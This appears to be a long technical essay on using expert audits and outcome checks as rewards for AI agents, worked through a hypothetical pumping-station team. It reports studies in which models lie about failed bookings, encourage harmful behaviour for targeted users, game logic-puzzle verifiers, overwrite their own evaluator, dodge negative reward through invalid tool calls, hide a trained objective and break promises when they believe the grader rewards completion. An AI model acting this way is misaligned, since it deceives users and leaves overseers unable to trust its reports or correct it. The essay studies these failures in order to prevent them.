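Before OpenAI released the update, automated evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small group of users. But the trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of verdict that had become part of the reward. Users who like flattery will rate a flattering model highly both in training and in the trial. Some expert testers, whose opinions weren't part of that reward, said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users liked it, and later called that the wrong decision.

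In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a Llama model that had already had safety training and trained it further, using feedback from simulated users as the reward. Other AI models played the users, so the experiment shows what such feedback can teach a model but not how often real people would give it.

In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. A real customer might give a thumbs-up and only discover at the airport that they had no booking.

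In another setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about harmful behavior such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and encourage the behavior, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no change from the original model. Spot checks could also miss the problem, because a random sample of 50 conversations has about a 36% chance of including none of these users.

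Attempts to fix these problems had mixed results. Williams and colleagues used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. In the therapy task, mixing in ordinary safety data improved scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

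Professional auditors have one advantage over users here. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its work, so it can't tailor its answer to that person. The invented team can keep this advantage by hiding from the agent which engineer will audit each report.

### Outcomes that cover only part of the aim

Outcome checks avoid some of the weaknesses of human verdicts, because a persuasive report doesn't affect whether a pumping station holds pressure. But they fail in other ways. The outcome may cover only part of what the developers want, or arrive too late to be useful. The agent may also achieve it in a way the developers didn't intend, or may be able to alter the test or the record.

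Software tests often check only part of what a change is meant to achieve. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI agents, compared test results with maintainers' verdicts in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Maintainers are the people who decide which changes enter a software project. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The patches came from five models released between 2024 and late 2025, so newer models may do better.

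The maintainers' verdicts also varied, so METR had them review 47 human-written patches that their projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68%. METR then divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model whose patches were approved 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, the approval rates were still about 24 percentage points below the test scores, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests wouldn't have been accepted.

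Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions, but in others the patch broke other code or failed to fix the problem. Each agent had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, so the rejections don't necessarily show the limits of what the agents can do.

METR compared two graders but didn't train anything on either, so its results show what a test-based reward would miss, not what an agent would learn from maintainers' verdicts. Those verdicts would cover more of the aim, but they would be noisy. Maintainers rejected 32% of the human patches that had previously been accepted. If those rejections were all random false negatives, J could be at most 0.68, and training would need roughly one and a half times as many steps. If the maintainers were instead enforcing personal preferences, the agent could learn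 those preferences.

### The right outcome by the wrong route

Suppose the invented team rewards its agent whenever a pumping station holds pressure after the recommended repair. The agent could recommend replacing every valve in the station. The pressure would hold, but the client would not get the diagnosis it paid for.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found a close equivalent in logic puzzles. The model gets descriptions of several trains, labeled by whether they go east, and has to find a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker applies the rule to the trains and confirms that it produces the right labels. A model can pass without finding any pattern by writing that train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east and so on.

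Helff and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model with this checker for about 500 steps. They also tracked the model's score on a stricter check, which renames the trains and retests the same answer. A real rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names doesn't. The two scores rose together until about step 250. Then the stricter score leveled off while the original kept climbing, and they ended about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In a second run that used the stricter check as the reward, the gap stayed close to zero.

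Some released models take the same shortcut of listing labels. GPT-5-nano did so on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles, while the larger GPT-5 did so on only 4 of all 1,000. GPT-4o and other models that apparently hadn't trained on automatic checks of this kind never did. More reasoning made the shortcut more common. GPT-5-mini went from never using it at its lowest reasoning setting to using it on more than 80 puzzles at its highest. Some of GPT-5's answers disguised the list as a rule, which a hurried human reviewer might accept.

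The stricter check removes this shortcut but doesn't guarantee the intended behavior. A model could still list a full description of each eastbound train instead of its name, and that list could pass the check after the trains are renamed without being a useful rule. The training result comes from one small model and one kind of puzzle, but it shows that a team can sometimes fix an outcome check by changing a detail that shouldn't matter and checking the same answer again. For example, the invented team could try the agent's diagnostic method on a second station with the same fault but different valve numbers.

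### Outcomes that arrive too late

Many important outcomes take months, so developers reward something they can measure sooner. Developers can collect a user's thumbs-up within seconds, but nobody knows for weeks whether the advice was good for the user. In its first statement about the GPT-4o update, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

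Waiting for the real outcome can also make the feedback out of date. Suppose a team updates its agent every week, and engineers need six months to confirm that a repair worked. The first outcomes would arrive after about 26 updates and would be for the kind of reports that the current agent might no longer write.

Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, trains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of real users, which arrive quickly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process. Cursor collects reactions to the current version, turns them into rewards and can release an updated version about every five hours. Because the cycle is short, the rewards mostly concern the version that is still in training. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make it easier to push a behavior past the point where it helps. They expect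 feedback to become rarer as agents take on longer tasks, but also clearer, because users will judge finished work.

Developers can also avoid the delay by using old cases. The invented team could give its agent the logs from a station that failed two years ago and compare its diagnosis with the fault that engineers eventually found. Researchers can train forecasting models in a similar way, by asking about events that have already happened but that the model hasn't learned about. In both cases, the developers have to keep later records away from the AI so that it can't earn the reward by looking up the answer.

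### When the agent can reach the record or the test

An agent can influence its training data without breaching any system's security. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed request to read a file. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Because those examples were discarded, it never received a negative reward for them. Counting invalid calls as failures fixed the problem.

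Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward couldn't penalize code Composer hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed that it was making far fewer edits and changed the reward. The invented team would face a similar problem if it ignored stations with missing pressure readings, because an agent could keep bad results from being counted by recommending repairs that take the sensor offline.

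If an agent can change the test that scores it, its reward may no longer depend on doing the task at all. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which a small model, Phi-4-mini, could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. By the end, it was hacking in 99.9% of attempts and solving only 1.2% of the problems. In runs of this kind, the model often tried to hack early on, failed and tried less, then later tried again and succeeded. This happened most readily when honest work earned little reward. A drop in attempted hacks partway through training is therefore not enough to show that the model won't hack later.

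Wu and colleagues partly countered this by finding a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with shortcuts and giving less weight in training to attempts where it was strong. The hacking rate fell to 24.9%, and the share of problems solved rose to 12.0%, which is still poor.

A simpler approach, where it's possible, is to secure the test. Gupta and Joshi also cite an audit of 13 leading models on tasks involving software tools, in which the models exploited the grader at rates from 0% to 22.3%. Making the graders more secure cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success. The audit tested finished models, so it doesn't show whether an agent trained against the improved graders would find new exploits.

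### Where outcome rewards held up

Outcome rewards have worked well when the check was close to the real aim and hard to pass without achieving that aim. The stricter check in the train puzzles is one example. Gupta and Joshi describe another, in which a model's most common answer to a math problem counted as correct only if it passed a check based on computer-verified proofs. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, almost the same as the 35.56 it reached when rewarded for matching the true answers.

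Cursor reports gains in a real product. Jackson and colleagues compared versions of Composer and found that the model's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These improvements are encouraging but small, and the measures may be close to the reward itself. For instance, more edits might also survive if the model avoided difficult ones.

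Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make hacking harder to get away with, because people trying to finish their work will complain if the model cheats. That's plausible when code visibly fails, but less convincing when users can't see the problem, as in the simulated booking task, or when they enjoy the behavior, as with flattery.

A model's score can rise even if it learns nothing from the outcomes used as rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on a well-known set of math problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Most of the gain from random rewards disappeared on a newer test, and such rewards did little for models from other families or made them worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the model may have already seen the older problems. Comparing a training run on real outcomes with one on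 random rewards can show how much the outcomes contributed.

### Announced audits of village roads

There is almost no direct evidence on how well careful expert audits hold up as a reward for AI agents. Wen and colleagues studied evaluators under time pressure, OpenAI trained on ordinary users' ratings, and Williams and colleagues simulated their users. The maintainers in METR's study reviewed code roughly as a careful auditor would, but nobody trained a model on their verdicts. It is still unknown whether an agent could learn to fool an engineer who opens the logs and reruns the calculations.

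A field experiment on people gives some idea of what to expect. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages about to build roads with public money. Each project normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit, but officials in a randomly chosen group of villages learned before construction began that an audit was certain. The auditors later read their findings aloud at a public village meeting, so officials caught stealing risked embarrassment and, in rare cases, prosecution.

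Olken checked whether this had worked without relying on the auditors. Independent engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate how much material the builders had used, and surveyors checked local prices and wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost with what the village reported spending. In AI training terms, the audits were part of the incentive and the engineers' estimates were the held-out labels.

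The audits reduced missing spending from 27.7% to 19.2%, according to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary from a research center on poverty. Actual spending on materials and labor moved closer to what the villages had reported, so the audits improved more than the paperwork.

But officials also gave more project jobs to members of their own families. According to J-PAL's summary, this kind of favoritism is harder for an audit to detect. Olken suggests that officials may have replaced one form of corruption with another, although the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that missing spending fell. The auditors mostly found procedural faults and seldom proof of theft, which may explain why so much money still went missing when an audit was certain.

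The audits may also have weakened a cheaper check. In some villages, Olken had encouraged residents to attend the meetings where officials accounted for the money. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) reanalyzed the experiment and found that this encouragement reduced missing spending only in villages without an announced audit. Similarly, the invented team's clients might read reports less carefully if they knew that experts were auditing those reports.

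The village road audits are a hopeful precedent for expert audits, since they improved the result that mattered despite being imperfect. But each village built only one road and prepared for one audit. An agent trained on audits would receive many verdicts, giving it far more chances to discover what the auditors don't check.

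## What an agent learns to aim for when audits set its reward

An agent trained on audits may learn to aim for the auditors' approval rather than for correct reports, even if the auditors make no mistakes. When their verdicts are always right, both aims earn the same reward.

In this section, an aim is a pattern of behavior. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues say in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* that a model has an objective if its behavior is consistent with pursuing that objective in a wide variety of settings, including ones it never met in training. The model doesn't have to represent the objective internally.

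*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a well-known example from a video game. An agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Developers could correct that by moving the coin around during training. An agent that aims for approval is harder to correct, because when audits set the reward, approval and reward always move together.

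### Four aims that fit the same audits

Suppose the invented team's cheap grader scores most reports, and an auditor's verdict replaces the grader's score on any report that is audited. At least four aims could explain an agent's good results on audited reports. In this table, an aim is "rewarded" if pursuing it earns the agent the best reward available.

| Kind of episode | Write a correct report | Please the cheap grader | Please the auditor | Raise whatever the team records as reward |
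|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader and auditor are both right | Rewarded | Rewarded | Rewarded | Rewarded |
| Grader is wrong, auditor is right | Rewarded | Penalized | Rewarded | Rewarded |
| Auditor is wrong, and the team records the verdict | Penalized | Rewarded only if the grader makes the same mistake | Rewarded | Rewarded |
| Auditor is wrong, but the team knows the truth and records that | Rewarded | Penalized if the grader makes the same mistake | Penalized | Rewarded |

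When the grader and the auditor agree, the episode rules out none of the aims the agent might have learned. When the grader likes a padded report and the auditor doesn't, training discourages pleasing the grader, which is a benefit of adding a stronger label source. But aiming to please the auditor is still consistent with the reward in every episode. The team could hire a second panel to overrule the auditors, and training would then discourage pleasing the auditors wherever the panel disagreed with them, but an agent that aimed to please whoever had the final say would lose no reward.

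An auditor's wrong verdict does harm if the team records it. For example, an auditor who prefers reports without awkward log entries penalizes the agent for including them, so training pushes the agent away from the aim the team wants.

Recording the truth in those episodes would discourage the agent from aiming to please the auditor. But the team usually doesn't know when an auditor is wrong, and if it did, it would correct the verdict. At best, it can use old cases in which engineers have since found the fault, and there may be few of these.

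Even these cases don't change the last column, because the training algorithm uses the recorded reward. An agent that aims for recorded reward can lose it only by wrongly guessing what the team will record, and further training improves its guesses. Højmark and colleagues make the same point about the usual remedy for a wrong aim, which is to train on a wider range of tasks. A policy that correctly predicts what the grader rewards will score well on the new tasks too.

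The four columns don't cover every possibility. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

### A model that exploited errors nobody had rewarded

At Anthropic, Marks and colleagues built a model with an aim of this kind so that other researchers could practice finding it. They first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on about 520,000 invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. Two of these errors were giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to health advice that tells people to see a doctor.

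They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors, first by imitating examples and then through reinforcement learning. They removed any example in which one of the other five errors could have come up, and the reward ignored those five. This is how often the model exploited an error when it had the chance:

| Stage | 47 trained errors | 5 held-out errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23% | 17% |
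| After the invented documents | 21% | 20% |
| After imitation | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

(The starting rates aren't zero because, for example, ordinary recipes sometimes contain chocolate.)

A model that had learned only 47 separate habits would have had no reason to exploit the other five errors more often. Marks and colleagues also gave the model several news articles, one of which described a new reward-model error, such as a liking for needless code blocks, and then asked about a different article. The trained model tended to work the new error into its answer, and did so more often than when the article described the tastes of mathematicians or other groups. The original model showed almost no such difference. A model trained without the invented documents exploited held-out and new errors much less, so the trained model seems to have been using what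 it had read about reward models.

This limits what a team can learn from exposure, which is how often a flaw appears multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. Exposure predicts which rewarded tricks will spread, but the five held-out errors spread without being rewarded. Suppose the pumping-station agent has learned to please auditors, and its training data includes a manual that allots auditors no time to open the logs. The agent might start leaving out awkward entries even if it had never been rewarded for doing so.

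However, Marks and colleagues instilled this aim almost directly. They produced the examples for imitation by instructing the model to maximize its reward model score, then deleted the instruction. Their experiment shows that an aim for favorable verdicts can extend to new errors, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such an aim.

They also trained the model to hide its aim. Under hostile questioning, the share of responses in which it discussed reward model errors fell from 39% to 3%. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three that could search its training data found the invented documents and worked out the aim, one in 90 minutes. The fourth team could only talk to the model and failed after more than 70 researcher-hours. Auditors who only read finished reports are in much the same position as the fourth team. Even access to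 the data may help less in practice, since a real agent's training data might never describe its aim. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released an open version of the model so that others can test ways of finding such aims.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues looked for the same kind of aim in a model that nobody had trained to have it. They used four checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

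To measure this, they make two copies of a checkpoint and train both on invented documents. For the first copy, the documents describe a grader that prefers one style of Python code and users who prefer another. For the second, the preferences are the other way round. The documents never describe how an AI responds, so the copies have no behavior to imitate. Both copies then write code for the same tasks, and the researchers compare how often each uses a given style:

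gap = rate when the grader prefers the style − rate when the users prefer it

If the first copy uses the style in 70% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. A negative gap means the model's choices favor the users.

The test works only if users disagree with the grader about style. Otherwise, a model that aimed only to help users might adopt the grader's style because it inferred that users liked it too. In early trials without this disagreement, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, reasoned that the leadership must agree, and adopted that style.

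The researchers checked the method on three versions of GPT-OSS-120B that they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. It mostly identified the party each version was trained to please, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of the four tests.

Experiments with o3 compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, averaging results over 14 coding tests. The gap in the grader's favor grew between the early and late checkpoints in all three comparisons. Comparisons that left out the grader changed much less, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to whatever it read. The growth was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

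Code style is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, and it then finds that it can't finish the task without the tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, and the other set reversed this. The model broke its promise this often:

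| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when the documents said the grader rewarded honesty. An auditor who saw only those results would have concluded that further training had improved the model. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

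Exploiting mistakes and aiming for the verdict also seem to be connected. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained GPT-OSS-120B on coding tasks until it learned to pass by altering the test files. On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favor was 33 points for the original model and 86 for the one that altered tests. For a version of another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The invented documents discussed only code style and never mentioned test files, so the training had apparently taught more than how to alter them. An auditor who never opens the logs may therefore do more damage than the missing log entries alone, because rewarding the omissions could make the agent more likely to aim for approval in general.

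The evidence for growth during training comes from one run, mostly on short programming tasks with automated graders. None of these experiments used expert audits as the reward. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The effect may appear only after much more reinforcement learning than Olmo 3 received. The method may also have failed, since Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before they got reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret.

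### Why the intended aim might win

An agent has to understand pumping stations to write correct reports, but if it aims to pass audits, it also has to understand the auditors. While the auditors are right, this extra knowledge earns it no more reward, so the intended aim of writing correct reports is simpler in one respect. Højmark and colleagues accept that a model can earn high rewards without representing the reward process. But taking the auditors into account may be a small step for a model that already knows a lot about how developers train models. In tests designed to bring out reasoning about graders, it appeared in about 30% of the o3 checkpoints' transcripts.

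The intended aim may also have a head start. Language models learn from human writing and then usually from examples of helpful answers, so an agent may already tend to do what clients ask before reinforcement learning begins. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which training strengthens whatever is already common. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for this with group relative policy optimization:

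gain per batch = learning constant × share of attempts with the behavior × their average advantage

The gain is an increase in log-weight, which determines how likely the behavior is. The formula describes behaviors, but it can be extended to aims. Suppose, hypothetically, that 60% of the agent's attempts aim at a correct report, 20% aim at the auditors' approval and 20% are careless and always fail. If attempts with either aim always pass, each aim has an average advantage of 0.5. The gain is then 0.30 times the constant for aiming at a correct report and 0.10 times the constant for aiming at approval, so aiming at a correct report becomes even more likely relative to aiming at approval.

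Suppose instead that attempts at a correct report pass only 70% of the time, because some tasks are hard and the auditors dislike awkward log entries, while attempts to win approval still always pass. The intended aim then gains about 0.10 and the aim at approval about 0.16, so the aim at approval starts to catch up. In this example, the intended aim keeps the larger gain as long as its attempts pass at least 78% of the time. Starting out more common helps the intended aim, but auditors' mistakes can cancel that benefit. The Beam report similarly found that behavior before reinforcement learning predicted behavior afterwards, though the frequency of a behavior could change dramatically. Starting frequency and advantage together gave better predictions than starting frequency alone.

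The forum post *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to suggest that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out rare. A comment on the post adds that this only happens if what the agent learns in one environment carries over to others.

Suppose the team spreads its 10,000 episodes over ten kinds of work instead of using them all for maintenance reports. A trick that works only in maintenance reports now gets a tenth of the practice, while "find out what the auditor wants" is useful in all 10,000 episodes, but so is "find out what the client needs." Variety therefore discourages narrow tricks, but it doesn't obviously favor learning what the auditor wants over learning what the client needs. Apollo Research argues that quantitative measurements, such as those from its Trait Selection Decomposition framework, would help test arguments like these.

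Some evidence suggests that good aims can generalize. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models at OpenAI on realistic scenarios that rewarded beneficial traits. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including ones outside the training areas, and the improvement held up under adversarial pressure. This is encouraging, and the o3 checkpoints had no training of this kind. But a model that aimed at its grader's approval could also do well on such benchmarks if it recognized what scores well.

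### When an aim at approval does harm

An agent that aims at approval is useful as long as it expects a verdict and the verdicts are right. If the team audits one report in ten at random, and the agent can't tell which, the way to win approval is to write every report well. A team that only wants reports its auditors can judge might reasonably accept such an agent.

Problems start when auditors can't judge the agent's work, or when the agent can tell they will never see it. Højmark and colleagues point out that without a grader, nothing ties a reward-seeking model's behavior to its developers' intentions. The agent's reason for seeking approval also matters. Apollo Research's *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* treats it as an open question whether reward-seeking models are harder to align. It says the strongest case for expecting this involves a model that pleases its overseers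 now to achieve something else later. Such a model would have no reason to keep pleasing auditors once they could no longer affect that later goal.

### A test the team could run

The team could tell the aims apart by changing the agent's beliefs about the auditors and checking whether its work changes. More audits of ordinary reports can't show this, but the team could adapt the o3 experiment. It would train two copies of its agent, each on a different set of invented documents about something harmless, such as whether a report should open with its conclusion. In one set, auditors want the conclusion first and clients want it last, and in the other, these preferences are reversed.

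Both copies would then write reports on the same 100 old cases. These are some possible results:

| Conclusion first when auditors want it first | Conclusion first when clients want it first | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15% | The agent follows the auditors |
| 20% | 75% | The agent follows the clients |
| 60% | 58% | The agent has a fixed habit, or the documents didn't work |

A program can check where the conclusion is, so the test uses none of the 1,000 audits. Putting the same information in the agent's instructions would take less work, but the agent might recognize the test. If the two copies behave alike, the team can check whether they absorbed the documents by asking them what auditors prefer. Copies that answer correctly may still not act on what they know, because Højmark and colleagues found that models could recall such facts when asked but didn't always use them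 in their work.

A result in the auditors' favor wouldn't prove that the agent would leave out log entries to please them, because the order of a report matters much less than its accuracy. The team could repeat the test with a more serious choice, as the o3 researchers did with honesty, but it would have to discard the copies afterwards.

The team should run the test before and after it trains the agent on audits. One set of documents might be more convincing than the other, which would bias any single result. Højmark and colleagues note that this kind of bias can't explain a change between two checkpoints that trained on the same documents.

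## Mixing a limited number of audited labels into training

Training on audits can teach an agent to aim for approval, so the invented team might prefer to train on the cheap grader alone and use all 1,000 audits for measurement. That works only if the errors the grader accepts are harmless. If the agent can exploit them, training has to include some more accurate verdicts, because the grader's own verdicts can't correct those errors.

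### What the grader's record can't settle

Moya and colleagues showed that a training log can look the same whether or not some passing responses are wrong. Their Proposition 4.2 covers a team that already knows some are wrong and wants to find out which. Suppose the grader passes both careful reports, which compare the logs with the sensor data, and hasty ones, which don't. In one case the careful reports are correct and the hasty ones are wrong, and in the other the reverse is true. The training log is the same in both cases, so a monitor that reads only the training log makes the same prediction about a given report in both. In at least one case, it is therefore wrong at least half the time.

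Proposition 4.3 extends this to attempts to fix the training. An adjustment based only on the record changes the policy the same way in both worlds. If it reduces hasty reports, it removes errors in one world and correct work in the other, so no such adjustment can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking correct responses. This includes the KL penalty, which limits how far the policy moves but provides no information about the right direction.

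These limits apply to guarantees, so a monitor can still do well by luck. Outside knowledge can also rule out one of the worlds, and audits add such knowledge to training one report at a time.

### Correcting the update with audits

Moya and colleagues designed a way to add audits to ordinary training. Each round goes like this:

1. The policy writes a batch of responses, and the grader passes or fails each one.
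2. The team audits passing responses at random, each with a known probability.
3. Every audited response that turns out to be wrong gets a weight of 1 divided by that probability. All other responses get zero.
4. The algorithm uses these weights to estimate which change to the model's parameters would make accepted errors more likely fastest.
5. It removes the part of that change that would alter the overall acceptance rate.
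6. It takes the usual training step on the grader's scores, then a further step in the opposite direction to the change from step 5.

The weights in step 3 make up for the reports nobody audited. In the invented team's first round, 600 of the 6,000 passing reports are wrong. Auditing 10% of the passes takes 600 audits and finds about 60 wrong reports. Each counts ten times, so the estimated total is 600 on average, which is correct, and usually falls between 450 and 750. Auditing 1% takes only 60 audits and finds about six wrong reports, each counting a hundred times. That estimate is also right on average, but it could easily be 100 or 1,100. The correction from sparse audits therefore points the right way on average but may point the wrong way in any single round.

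Step 5 protects correct work by holding the acceptance rate steady. If wrong and correct reports share a confident tone, training that makes the wrong ones less likely can also make the correct ones less likely. When the acceptance rate is steady, any fall in wrong responses that pass comes with an equal rise in correct ones that pass, as long as the grader never fails a correct response.

The test used the digit-replacement task in which copying a misleading hint was enough to pass. These are averages over five runs, except for the first row, which is the shared starting point:

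| Training | Passing responses audited | Responses that passed | Responses that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | None | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| Grader alone | None | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Audit correction | All | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Audit correction | Half | 99.1% | 93.9% |
| Audit correction | A quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| Audit correction without step 5 | A quarter | 99.5% | 96.1% |

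Runs with a quarter of the passes audited used 72 audits on average, compared with 293 for full auditing. The small differences among the audited runs are within the normal variation between runs. Runs with step 5 reached the same final result faster. With full auditing, 85.0% of responses were correct after five rounds with step 5, compared with 65.6% without it.

These impressive results came under very favorable conditions. The audits were perfect because a program supplied every right answer. The model was small and had learned one main trick, copying the hint, so each audit that caught it helped suppress it everywhere. If a real agent had dozens of separate flaws, each in 1% of its passing reports, 72 random audits would catch each flaw less than once on average.

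The guarantee also requires every passing response to have some chance of an audit. When the researchers audited the same set of responses throughout simulations with simpler policies, accepted errors stayed common if that set was small. The guarantee doesn't cover auditors who consistently miss certain kinds of errors. If the team's auditors never open the logs, a report with missing log entries counts as correct in step 3, and the correction doesn't affect it.

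### Alternating with a perfect grader

Audits can also replace the cheap grader completely for some training steps. Egashira and colleagues tried this by switching from their deliberately broken graders to the perfect grader at regular intervals.

How often they had to switch to the perfect grader depended on the damage. When the broken grader had caused a plateau, using the perfect grader every 10 steps was mostly enough, and training slowed instead of stalling. When rewarding the word "python" had caused a collapse, using the perfect grader every 10 steps delayed the collapse only slightly, but using it every other step prevented it. That fits their earlier finding that the models didn't exploit "python" when it earned a pass only half the time.

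In most cases the models kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic, which passed both graders. The broken grader then passed every response, so the models learned only from the perfect grader. The invented team's agent would likewise write better reports, but the cheap grader would no longer distinguish good reports from bad ones, so training would stop making progress when the audits ran out.

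The team's 1,000 expert audits would cover fewer than four steps, because each step in the experiment had 256 responses. Over 500 steps, grading one step in ten would take 12,800 perfect verdicts, and grading one in two would take 64,000. At $200 each, that would cost $2.56 million or $12.8 million. Alternation therefore suits a team whose better grader is slow or moderately expensive, such as a larger AI model or a long test suite. A team that relies on human experts has to audit a smaller share of the responses.

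### How large a penalty random audits need

The simplest way to spread them is to audit a random share of reports and penalize the agent whenever an auditor finds that a passing report is wrong. Suppose a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0. The team audits a fraction r of reports, and a wrong report that an auditor catches earns −P. A wrong report that fools the grader but not the auditor then earns, on average:

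(1 − r) − rP

An honest attempt that fails earns 0, so cheating earns more on average unless the penalty P is greater than (1 − r) ÷ r, where r is the share of reports audited. That threshold is 19 when the team audits 5% of reports, 9 at 10% and 3 at 25%. Replacing the grader's pass with a fail is the same as setting P to 0, so cheating would still earn much more than failing honestly.

The audit correction uses the same arithmetic. Apart from step 5 and some rescaling, it subtracts a multiple of 1 ÷ r from the reward of every wrong report an auditor catches. When that multiple is 1, the report earns 1 − 1 ÷ r, which is the break-even penalty.

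An agent that can often succeed honestly needs less deterrence. If honest work passes with probability s and a fraction r of reports is audited, the penalty only has to exceed (1 − r − s) ÷ r. With 10% of reports audited, the penalty has to exceed 3 when honest work succeeds 60% of the time, and no penalty is needed when it succeeds 95% of the time. On tasks the agent almost never gets right, the threshold is about 9. The team therefore needs either larger penalties or more audits on its hardest requests.

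This table shows the average reward for different kinds of report when the team audits 10% of them:

| Report | No audits | Penalty of 0 | Penalty of 9 | Penalty of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, and auditors agree | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, but auditors would fail it | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong, and only the grader misses it | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong, and auditors miss it too | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
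| Wrong, and the grader catches it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A wrong report that fools the auditors earns the full reward, however large the penalty is. The audits remove the reward for every other kind of cheating, which previously earned just as much, so the penalty pushes the agent toward errors the auditors miss.

Auditors who reject correct reports make this worse. If they would reject a fraction f of correct reports, a correct report earns 1 − f on average at the break-even penalty. METR's maintainers rejected 32% of previously accepted patches. If auditors rejected correct reports at that rate, a correct report would earn 0.68 on average, while one written to fool them would earn 1. The team should check how often its auditors reject correct reports before raising the penalty.

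The formula also assumes that training responds to the average reward. This isn't quite true of group relative policy optimization, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, because a large penalty also increases that standard deviation. Suppose four of eight reports use a trick that only the grader misses, the other four fail honestly, and the team audits 10% of reports with a penalty of 9. In about two-thirds of such groups, no report that uses the trick is audited, so each of the four has an advantage of +1, for a total of +4. When an auditor catches one of the four, their combined advantage is only about −1. The average total across all such groups is about +2.2, so training still favors the trick. Even an unlimited penalty would only reduce that average to about +2.1.

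The team can avoid this by leaving out the division, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does, or by applying the correction after it. Gupta and Joshi note that methods for correcting random grader errors apply the correction afterward, because the normalization would otherwise cancel it. The audit correction avoids most of the problem similarly, because it is a separate step after the ordinary update.

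### Choosing which reports to audit

Random audits waste money on reports that the grader has already judged correctly. An obvious alternative is to audit the reports the agent is least sure about, but the evidence for this is disappointing. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained models on math problems with true answers for only 20% of them. On the other 80%, the model's own most common answer counted as correct. The researchers compared several ways to choose the 20%:

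| Problems that got true answers | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20%, chosen by how much the model's answers varied | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
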